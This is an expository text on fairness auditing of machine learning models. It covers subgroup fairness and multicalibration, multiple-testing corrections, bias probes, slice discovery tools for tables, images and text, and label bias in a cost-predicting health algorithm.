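Suppose a lender receives 100 applications each from men of race A, women of race A, men of race B and women of race B. It approves every man of race A and every woman of race B, and rejects everyone else. The selection rates are:

| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

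If a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women as applicants, and approves all the Black men and white women but no one else, audits by sex and by race will each find no gap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example and calls the pattern fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it. Comparing error rates can miss the same problem. If ability to repay is unrelated to sex and race, half of the applicants who would default get a loan in each sex and each race, even though all of them do in two of the four groups and none do in the other two.

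The auditor could check the intersections too, but their number grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with four values each define 5⁵ = 3,125 groups, including the whole population, if a group can leave any attribute unspecified. A computer can check these almost instantly. Ten such attributes define nearly 10 million groups, and thirty define about 10²¹, too many to check one by one.

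An auditor also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model does badly on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a simple rule on the protected attributes. The rule may be a conjunction, such as "women over 50 of race B", or a linear threshold, which adds up weighted attributes and includes everyone whose total is above a cut-off.

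### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues measure how badly a model treats a group with two numbers:

- α, the group's share of the population
- β, the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall selection rate, ignoring the sign

A model satisfies their standard if α × β is at most a chosen limit γ for every group in the collection. For the men of race A, the product is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. In the version for false positive rates, α is the share of the population that belongs to the group and is actually negative, and β compares the group's false positive rate with the overall one.

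Under this definition, a gap of 50 points for 2% of the population counts as much as a gap of 2.5 points for 40% of it, because the gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.01 in both cases. With γ set at 0.01, a group that makes up 1% or less of the population can never violate the standard, even if the model rejects all its members and accepts everyone else. This is a serious weakness if the auditor is worried about small minorities. Kearns and colleagues argue that some allowance of this kind is necessary because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups.

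The weighting keeps the amount of data manageable. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate, for each group, the share of all applicants who belong to it and get approved. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 4,600 applicants are enough to estimate this share for one group to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. About 14,700 are enough for all 3,125 groups at once, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But an error of two percentage points in a share of all applicants can mean a large error in the selection rate of a small group.

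### Why finding the worst subgroup is hard in theory

When there are too many groups to list, the auditor needs an algorithm that finds a badly treated group without checking each one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. The argument is simplest for a model that approves half of all applicants:

1. The auditor makes a table of each applicant's protected attributes and the model's decision, leaving out everything else.
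2. Any group can serve as a rule for guessing the decision: guess "approved" for members and "rejected" for everyone else.
3. If the group has a share α of the applicants and a selection rate of ½ + β, the rule is right about α(½ + β) of the applicants who are members and are approved. It is also right about the rejected non-members, who make up ½ − α(½ − β).
4. Adding these gives an accuracy of ½ + 2αβ. If the group's selection rate is ½ − β instead, the opposite rule has this accuracy.

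The group with the largest weighted gap therefore gives the most accurate rule. In the lender example, the rule "approved if a man of race A" is right for 75% of applicants, because it is wrong only for the women of race B.

The auditor is now looking for a rule that predicts the decisions better than a coin toss. The collection may not contain a perfect rule, because the decisions may also depend on income and other things missing from the table. Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means the algorithm doesn't assume that any rule fits the data exactly, and "weak" means it only has to do somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in the collection does.

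The equivalence also works in the other direction. Anyone with a fast and reliable auditing algorithm could take a learning problem, present its labels as a model's decisions, and use the group the algorithm finds as a prediction rule. Earlier research had shown, under standard assumptions about what computers can do, that no algorithm solves every such learning problem in polynomial time, even for conjunctions and linear thresholds. So no fast auditing algorithm can be guaranteed to work on every dataset. The same holds for false positive rates, where the auditor uses only the people who are actually negative.

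This worst-case result shows that difficult datasets exist, but an ordinary file of loan applications may not be one of them. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often find accurate rules in real data, even for types of rule that are hard to learn in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues' equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so an algorithm that can learn to predict the decisions in a particular file can also audit that file. The result also matters little for an audit of five attributes, because listing all the groups is easy.

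But a search that finds no badly treated group is only weak evidence that none exists, because the algorithm may have missed one. The practical search tools in the next section have the same limitation. When an algorithm does report such a group, anyone can confirm the gap by counting.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

A developer can use the same search while training a model. Kearns and colleagues set this up as a game between two algorithms, a learner that wants few errors and an auditor that looks for unfair treatment. In each round:

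1. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties, using the average of the auditor's penalties so far.
2. The auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates, averaged over all the learner's classifiers so far. If the gap is above γ, it imposes a penalty for that group.

The final model picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each case. Kearns and colleagues proved that, if both players can solve their search problems perfectly, one version of the game gets close to the most accurate fair model in a polynomial number of rounds. Their experiment used a simpler version, whose guarantee holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and replaced the perfect searches with linear regression.

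The data described 1,994 American communities with 122 features each, and the task was to predict which 30% had the most violent crime. The auditor could define groups by linear thresholds on 18 features, including the racial make-up of the community and of its police force, and average incomes by race. Most runs stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from a model with an error of about 12% and a weighted gap of 0.025 to one with an error of about 21% and no gap. A weighted gap of 0.025 could mean a difference of ten percentage points for a group whose low-crime communities make up a quarter of the data. Predicting low crime for every community would also have left no gap, but the error would have been 30%.

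Removing the gap therefore caused a large loss of accuracy here, and "no gap" means only that a search using linear regression didn't find one. Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the fairness would hold in new communities.

### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three co-authors independently proposed multicalibration, a standard for scores that Kearns and colleagues describe as the counterpart of their own. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, not just a few broad ones.

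Suppose the lender gives 1,000 borrowers a default score of 0.3, with 250 in each combination of sex and race. Half of the men of race A and half of the women of race B default, but 10% of the other two groups do. The default rate is 30% for men, for women and for each race, so the score is calibrated for all of them. It isn't multicalibrated over the intersections, because it understates the risk for the first two groups and overstates it for the other two.

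Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for producing multicalibrated scores, but it needs an algorithm for agnostic learning, so it requires the same hard search. Multicalibration also doesn't equalise error rates, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to any two groups with different base rates.

### False alarms when an auditor tests many groups

Even an auditor who can list all the groups has a statistical problem. If a model treats everyone alike and the auditor tests 3,125 groups at the 5% level, about 156 of them will show a significant gap by chance. (The real number would be somewhat lower, because some groups are too small for any result to be significant.)

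The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group's p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there is no true gap) must be 0.000016 or lower. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. But it also raises the required z-score from 1.96 to about 4.3, so the auditor needs about 1,300 people per group instead of 385 to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% with the same power.

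The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, apply it to audits as follows:

1. Sort the p-values of all *m* groups from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with *k*/*m* times the chosen rate.
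3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and flag the first *k* groups.

With ten groups and a rate of 10%, for example, an auditor might get these results (the remaining four p-values are all 0.3 or higher):

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | Yes |
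| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | No |

The auditor flags the fourth group, even though it misses its own limit, because the fifth group meets its limit. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would flag only the first two groups, and an uncorrected test would flag six. The auditor can't tell from the procedure which flags are false, and the 10% is an average over many audits, so more than 10% of the flags in any one audit can be false.

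### Certifying or flagging many groups together

Wrongly certifying a model as safe for a group does more harm than wrongly flagging a problem, because it leaves people exposed to a model believed to be safe, whereas a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for flagging and a stricter method for certifying.

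The stricter method computes limits for the gaps in all groups so that, with a probability of, say, 95%, all the limits are correct at once. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new samples by drawing cases from the existing data with replacement. For each artificial sample, the auditor records the largest deviation from the original estimates in any group. The safety margin for every group is the value that this largest deviation stays below in 95% of the samples. Overlapping groups tend to deviate together, and the bootstrap accounts for this, so it needs less data than the Bonferroni correction.

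Tiny groups would make the largest deviation enormous, which would make every other group's margin too wide to be useful. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each deviation according to the group's size. Small groups still get wide margins, but they no longer widen the margins of the other groups.

On ProPublica's COMPAS data, the flagging method checked roughly 50 combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates more than five percentage points above the average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high rates were concentrated in the younger ones. An audit by race alone would have missed these differences by age. The certifying method established with 90% confidence that, among defendants rated high-risk, the share who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This supports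 Northpointe's claim that a high score did not overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants. This finding is less secure than the first, because ProPublica's mistake in assembling the two-year data distorted predictive values more than false positive rates.

The guarantees hold exactly only for large samples. In simulations where the limits should have been right 90% of the time, they were right in 81% to 87% of runs with 100 to 400 cases and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. Tang and colleagues proposed replacing the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, which measures how far the weights of the observed cases would have to shift to make a supposed gap fit the data. With both methods set to 95%, the limits were right 89% to 93% of the time with the bootstrap and about 94% to 95% with empirical likelihood. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, a simplified version of empirical likelihood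 cut the computing time from 50 minutes to about two seconds but was no more accurate than the bootstrap in that setting.

Overlap between groups, such as "women" and "women over 50", matters for flagging too. Cherian and Candès proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works for overlapping groups if the audited quantity is a yes or no, such as whether the model wrongly flagged someone. Tang and colleagues' proof covers only groups that share no members. Neither proof covers groups the auditor found by searching the same data. For that case, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to find suspicious groups and the other to test them.

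Auditors should also check what a fairness certificate establishes. Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test finds no significant gap. Cherian and Candès require evidence that the gap is within a stated tolerance, and Singh and colleagues recommend the same standard for proving a model fair.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) also uses a tolerance, but to prove violations. Its strict test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of large samples, even when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance. The paper adds a more sensitive screening test for early warnings. The most powerful version of this test raises an alarm 12.6% of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance. It also flags 5% of groups that are well within the tolerance, or about 50 out of 1,000, however much data the auditor collects. Loosening the strict test to 12.6%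 looks like a better choice. According to the paper's own formulas, it would detect more violations, and its false alarms for groups well within the tolerance would disappear as the data grow.

### Bias probes

The methods above work on an existing record of decisions. An auditor with black-box access can also choose which cases to send to the model, but the model's owner may object that enough answers would let the auditor copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes a method meant to measure unfairness while revealing less about the model.

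The groups are the values of one attribute, such as four age bands, and the auditor wants to know the largest difference in selection rates between any two of them. Each query contains one person from every group, and the owner returns only the differences between the model's decisions. For a man and a woman, the answer is +1 if the model selects only the man, −1 if it selects only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. A bias probe is a function that predicts these answers. The auditor starts with a collection of candidate probes and repeats three steps:

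1. Draw a combination of people at random from a pool.
2. If all remaining candidates predict the same answer, skip it. Otherwise, send the query.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.

Finally, the auditor picks any remaining candidate and calculates the gaps from its predictions. With a probability that the auditor sets in advance, such as 95%, this candidate is wrong for at most a share ε of combinations, so the error in any gap is at most 2ε. For a given collection of candidates, the number of queries grows at most roughly with 1/ε, whereas ordinary sampling needs a number that grows with 1/ε². The number of queries also depends on how varied the candidates are. If many of them differ from the true probe on only one combination each, the auditor may have to check those combinations one by one. The exact bounds need some caution, because the relation the paper states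 between its two measures of this variety is the reverse of the one in its proof.

The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates matches the real model, so the auditor must know roughly what type of model the owner uses, which ordinary sampling doesn't require. The basic method also assumes honest answers. A more robust version sends many similar queries and takes the most common answer. This works if fewer than half of the answers are wrong, either because the owner falsified them or because the similar cases really differ. If 1,000 queries would be enough with an honest owner, the formula gives about 34 repetitions of each query when 10% of answers are wrong and about 530 when 40% are. In a test on COMPAS data with a 40% chance of falsification, the average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of an audit that tried to reconstruct the model rose from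 zero to 0.074.

Ajarra and Basu describe a fundamental trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably. Their evidence mostly shows that an audit can reveal less than a full reconstruction does. They measure leakage by how many possible models the answers to an auditor's queries rule out. If the answers reduce 1,000 possible models to 20, the leakage is log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. In their experiments, bias probes leaked much less than reconstruction and still gave accurate estimates of the gap. They also proved that, in the worst case, it is computationally hard to find a small set of these probes that would identify any model in a given collection. That doesn't rule out an approximate copy, or an exact one made with more queries.

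The protection is also incomplete, because an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions. If the model selects half of each group, this happens in half of the queries with two groups. With four groups, the answer hides the decisions only if all four are the same, which happens one time in eight. The auditor may need the hidden information, because differences alone don't give the impact ratio. A ten-point gap could mean selection rates of 50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.8, or rates of 20% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5.

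Bias probes also don't solve the problem of intersections. If there are five attributes with four values each, an auditor could treat each full combination as one value of a single attribute, but every query would then have to include 1,024 people, one from each combination.

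## How well do automatic tools find the groups on which a model fails?

Auditors who only compare groups chosen in advance can miss failures they didn't think of. For example, a model that reads X-rays might do badly on images from one type of scanner. Slice discovery tools search for such failures automatically. They take a model's results on labelled test cases and look for slices, which are coherent groups of cases with unusually high error rates. A group is coherent if a person can say what its cases have in common.

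In a table of loan applicants, the columns provide the descriptions of groups. Images and texts usually have no such columns, so the tools for them work differently.

### Searching a table

Chung, Kraska and colleagues introduced SliceFinder in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018). SliceFinder defines slices by combinations of attribute values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", and compares the model's average loss on each slice with its average loss on the rest of the data. The paper uses log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the true answer a lower probability. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always answers "50%" scores 0.69.

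A slice has to pass two tests. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and spread, checks whether the gap could be chance. The effect size measures whether the gap is large enough to matter:

effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

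In one example, a model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates. The incomes of men and people with doctorates may be harder to predict, so their higher losses don't show that the model treats them unfavourably. The auditor still has to check whether the errors help or harm them.

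SliceFinder first tests slices defined by single conditions, then pairs and longer combinations, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for. It limits false alarms from testing many slices. It never reports a narrower version of a slice that already qualifies, so if "women" qualifies, it won't report "women over 60", even if the model does much worse on them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the most interesting slices. They also point out that because the search stops early, the auditor can't be sure the reported slices are the worst.

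Their own tool, SliceLine, gives every slice a score:

score = α × (*r* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*N* − 1)

Here *r* is the slice's average error divided by the overall average, and *N* is the total number of cases divided by the number in the slice. The weight α sets how much a high error counts relative to a small size. SliceLine returns the slices with the highest positive scores. By default, it ignores slices with fewer than 32 cases or less than 1% of the data, whichever limit is higher.

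A slice can't contain more cases, or more total error, than any broader slice that contains it. So if only 25 people in the data are over 80, SliceLine can skip every combination that includes "over 80". It uses similar limits on the score to skip other combinations, and is still guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices. But it isn't guaranteed to be fast, because the search is hard in the worst case, as the previous section explained, and on some datasets the tool can skip very little.

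The result depends heavily on α. A slice with a tenth of the cases has an *N* of 10. With α at 0.9, it gets a positive score only if its average error is more than twice the overall average, and with α at 0.6, only if more than seven times. With α at 0.5, the default in the paper's pseudocode, no slice can get a positive score, because a tenth of the cases can't have more than ten times the average error.

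### Splitting on age without age bands

Both tools first cut continuous attributes, such as age, into bands. If a model fails for people under 25 and one of the bands runs from 20 to 29, that band mixes people it fails with people it doesn't. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, avoids the bands with a method from psychometrics, where researchers check whether a test question is harder for one group than for equally able people in another. For age, the main version works like this:

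1. Sort the cases by age and calculate each error, the prediction minus the true value.
2. Subtract the average error from each one, then add up the results from the youngest person to the oldest.
3. Take the running total's largest distance from zero and divide it by the standard deviation of the errors times √*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. A result above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.
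4. Split the cases at the point where the total was furthest from zero, and repeat the test in each part.

If the errors have nothing to do with age, the running total fluctuates around zero. Suppose instead that a model underestimates the youngest 20 of 100 people by one point each and is exactly right about the rest. The average error is −0.2, so the total falls by 0.8 for each of those 20, to −16, and then climbs back to zero. Dividing 16 by the standard deviation, 0.4, and by the square root of the number of people, 10, gives 4, far above the limit. One test covers every possible age cut-off, though FairTree does correct for testing several attributes.

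It then runs the same test on the squared errors, after removing any shift that the first test found. The first test detects bias, meaning predictions that are systematically too high or too low for a group, and the second detects variance, meaning more erratic predictions. For example, an automatic essay marker could consistently mark non-native speakers too low, which is bias, or mark some of them accurately and others arbitrarily, which is variance. Debelak suggests that bias may require the developer to train the model differently, while variance often requires more or better data about the group.

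Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay marks from 1 to 4. In the table, one of five yes-or-no attributes is linked to a 0.3-mark shift for half of the writers. A false alarm is a detection when there is no shift. SliceLine ran with α set to 0.9.

| Essays | FairTree detections | FairTree false alarms | SliceLine detections | SliceLine false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 2% | 95% | 94% |
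| 200 | 89% | 3% | 85% | 76% |
| 500 | 100% | 3% | 66% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 66% | 3% |

Sagadeeva and Boehm left out significance tests because they thought that large minimum sizes and manual inspection made false discoveries unlikely. The table shows that false discoveries can occur in small samples, but Debelak also lowered SliceLine's minimum size to 10 cases. With 100 essays, a combination of two evenly split attributes contains about 25, so the usual minimum of 32 would have excluded most of these combinations. With α at 0.6, SliceLine found nothing in any simulation. Debelak describes α as a threshold to tune, but the result follows from the formula. At that setting, a slice with half of the cases would have needed 1.67 times the average error to be found, far more than the planted shifts produced.

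FairTree also often misses problems in small groups. With 500 essays and a shift of 0.25 marks, it detected the problem in 91% of runs when the affected group had 100 members, but in only 32% when it had 50. It can also identify the wrong attribute as the cause. In one simulation, the marker penalised an essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem but identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of runs. Flagging gender would still be useful if the penalty lowered one sex's marks, but it would lead the developer to look for the wrong fault.

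In a separate set of simulations with 500 essays, FairTree correctly labelled 89% of the pure bias problems and 83% of the pure variance problems. It labelled problems less accurately on about 9,000 real census records, where Debelak added a constant error to the predictions for people under 25 and random noise to those for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree found both faults and ignored a meaningless control column, but labelled each fault as a mixture of bias and variance. Debelak suggests this is probably because small natural deviations become significant in a sample this large. A slower version, which shuffles the group memberships 5,000 times to see what chance would produce, labelled both faults correctly, although it had missed far more problems in most of the simulations.

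The same data showed that grouping values into bands can cause errors. With ages and hours grouped by tens, FairTree put the age break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine missed both planted faults and instead reported men, for whom the model had a natural weakness.

### Images and text

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a known failure in some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. The models rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often make mistakes on patients without one, and a missed collapse in an untreated patient can be fatal. If a dataset records only the diagnosis, an auditor can't compare the model's errors on patients with and without a drain.

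Domino searches for such groups in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and can place a phrase near the images it describes.
2. **Cluster.** Domino groups images that have similar embeddings and also share the same true label and the same prediction. One cluster might contain X-rays without drains on which the model missed a collapsed lung. A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the content.
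3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the cluster. It then picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

This requires only black-box access to the audited model, along with correct labels for the test cases.

To measure how often the method works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known slice on which the model did badly because the slice was rare in the training data, the model had learned a misleading correlation (like the one with chest drains), or many of the slice's training labels were wrong. Some models were trained on the altered data, while others were simulations that made errors at a chosen rate.

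Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. But simply sorting the cases by their true and predicted classes worked better than Domino at recovering slices based on misleading correlations in photographs. These results are from 2022, and later methods have improved on them.

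### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A benchmark can show whether a cluster matches a known slice, but in practice somebody has to look at the cluster and work out what is wrong with the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this.

Researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and asked 15 computer science students to examine clusters of photographs containing an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. The clusters came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random. For each cluster, a student saw 20 photographs and described a group on which the model seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched the description. They counted a description as correct if the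 model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fit the description (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

With both tools, significantly more photographs fitted the description than with random errors, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each of the others. The three students who examined each cluster all gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

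Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a cluster. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two tools' clusters. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the tools choose cases. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in any weather, and the data contain 300 photographs of stop signs in snow. The model will miss about 30 of them. A tool that groups similar errors can put 20 of these in one cluster. Someone who sees the cluster could wrongly conclude that the model does worse in snow, because the cluster leaves out the 270 or so snowy photographs that the model got right.

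An auditor should treat a cluster as a suggestion and test it on a fresh sample of cases that fit its description, including those the model gets right.

### Testing a suspicion stated in words

Finding all those cases by hand is slow. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) present SemSlicer in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, a tool that uses language models to find them in text. The user types a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a question ("Is the text related to Muslim?"). A strong model, GPT-4 in their tests, answers it for a few texts, and a smaller, cheaper model uses these as examples to label the whole dataset. Unlike a keyword search, this can find relevant comments that never use the word.

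Yang and colleagues compared SemSlicer's selections with 26 already labelled slices using the F1 score, which is high only if the tool finds most of the right texts and selects few wrong ones. The average score was 72% without human help and 76% when a person helped write the question. The selections were accurate enough to detect all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 comments for one criterion cost about $1.70, while human workers would have cost an estimated $432.

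The scores were much lower for some small groups. In a set of online comments, the automatic version scored 30% for comments about men, 43% for women and 41% for homosexuality, and each group made up less than 3% of the data. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the original labels. The researchers checked 40 comments that the tool seemed to have selected wrongly and judged that 24 did belong, such as a comment mentioning "church" in the group about Christians.

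A tool can also apply a criterion differently than its user intended. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about unequal power and got a more useful slice after changing the criterion. SemSlicer can't suggest a criterion that nobody has thought of, so it complements slice discovery.

### More coherent clusters and clearer causes

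Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, try to make the clusters themselves easier to interpret. Their method links each case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. A slice is compact if its members have many links to each other, and the method looks for the slice with the best combination of high loss and many links. On 886 settings from Domino's benchmark, they measured what share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered slice belonged to the known one:

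| Type of slice | Domino | Compactness method |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 36% | 47% |
| Rare in training | 53% | 61% |
| Wrong labels | 52% | 61% |

In a collection of celebrity portraits, the method found a cluster of blond men on whom a hair-colour model was right 34% of the time, compared with 76% for all blond people. In driving scenes, it found that a detector did poorly on pedestrians at night. The user has to choose the slice size in advance, and the method assumes that neighbours in the embedding have something meaningful in common. Greater coherence also doesn't solve the problem that Johnson and colleagues found. The 34% accuracy is for the men in the cluster, who may not be typical of all the blond men in the data.

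Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, address a different weakness. Domino's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may have nothing to do with why the audited model failed. CB-SLICE works only with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium-sized" or "lake in the background", and then use only these to predict the class. For the cases that the model got wrong, it:

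1. changes one predicted concept at a time and keeps the concepts that affect the final answer most
2. clusters the cases by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts
3. labels each cluster with the concepts that would do most to move its members to another cluster if they changed

On four image datasets with known biases, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical cases in CB-SLICE's best-matching clusters belonged to the known slices, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. CB-SLICE also gave more specific explanations. One of its clusters contained land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds. CB-SLICE attributed these errors to the model wrongly predicting that the birds were "medium-sized"; about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Watery backgrounds alone did not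 seem to explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

CB-SLICE requires accurate concept labels for training and a list of concepts that covers the causes of failure. Most systems auditors encounter are not concept bottleneck models, although developers can build one on top of an existing network. Konforti and colleagues also judged the newly discovered slices only by looking at examples. Because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, its clusters don't show how often the model succeeds on similar cases.

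### Invented failures, unstable clusters and blind spots

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from failures that researchers created or already knew about. To check a tool's results, researchers have to define the groups by attributes that somebody has already labelled, and Yu and colleagues warn that this can overlook other patterns of failure. The usual scoring is also generous, because it counts only the cluster that best matches the known group, and an auditor who doesn't already know the group can't tell which cluster that is. A cluster can also get a perfect score if its ten most typical cases all belong to the group, even if it misses most of the group.

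The clusters also depend on choices with no obvious right answer, such as how many clusters to use. Konforti and colleagues note that this number strongly affects the clusters' quality, yet users often choose it by rule of thumb. Results also vary by chance between runs. In their tests on the celebrity portraits with an ordinary neural network, Domino's average score over five runs was 61%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

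Researchers have tried to make the clusters less arbitrary. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) groups X-rays by their frequency content and merges similar groups until the distance between them reaches a limit, set at the median distance between images. The user no longer has to set the number of clusters, but the limit is still a choice. *GH-ESD* (2025) avoids sharp boundaries, which it describes as sensitive to noise. It scores how well each case fits a suspected cause and checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves.

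The embedding can be a more serious problem because it limits what the clustering can find. If it places X-rays with and without a chest drain in the same spot, no method that relies on it can separate them by content. In tests on photographs, Domino scored nearly 15 percentage points lower when it used the audited model's own internal activity as the embedding instead of CLIP. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it may reflect social biases and make some underrepresented groups harder to find. They also worry that tools like theirs could give developers "a false sense of security", and recommend also testing models on accurately labelled, representative data.

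## What if the records used to judge the model are themselves wrong?

Auditors calculate a model's error rates by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, called labels, so wrong labels can make the error rates wrong too. An organisation may record an outcome less fully for one group than for another, or record only a proxy for what it wants to know. When the resulting errors differ between groups, the problem is called label bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Labels can also be missing altogether. For example, when a lender refuses a loan, it has no record of whether the applicant would have repaid it.

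### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. Many use commercial risk scores to choose these patients, and by industry estimates such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

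The tool did not use race, and ordinary audits would have found little wrong with it. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those with the top 3% of scores, so the tool selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it predicted them about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

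Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the tool's scores with patients' health because they had its inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

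The reason was that the health system spent less on them. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that patients' distrust of doctors or doctors' bias may also play a part. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

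To show the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures often appear as the effect of choosing a better target, but retraining a model on a different label changed the share by less. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data and looked at the top 3% of each:

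| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

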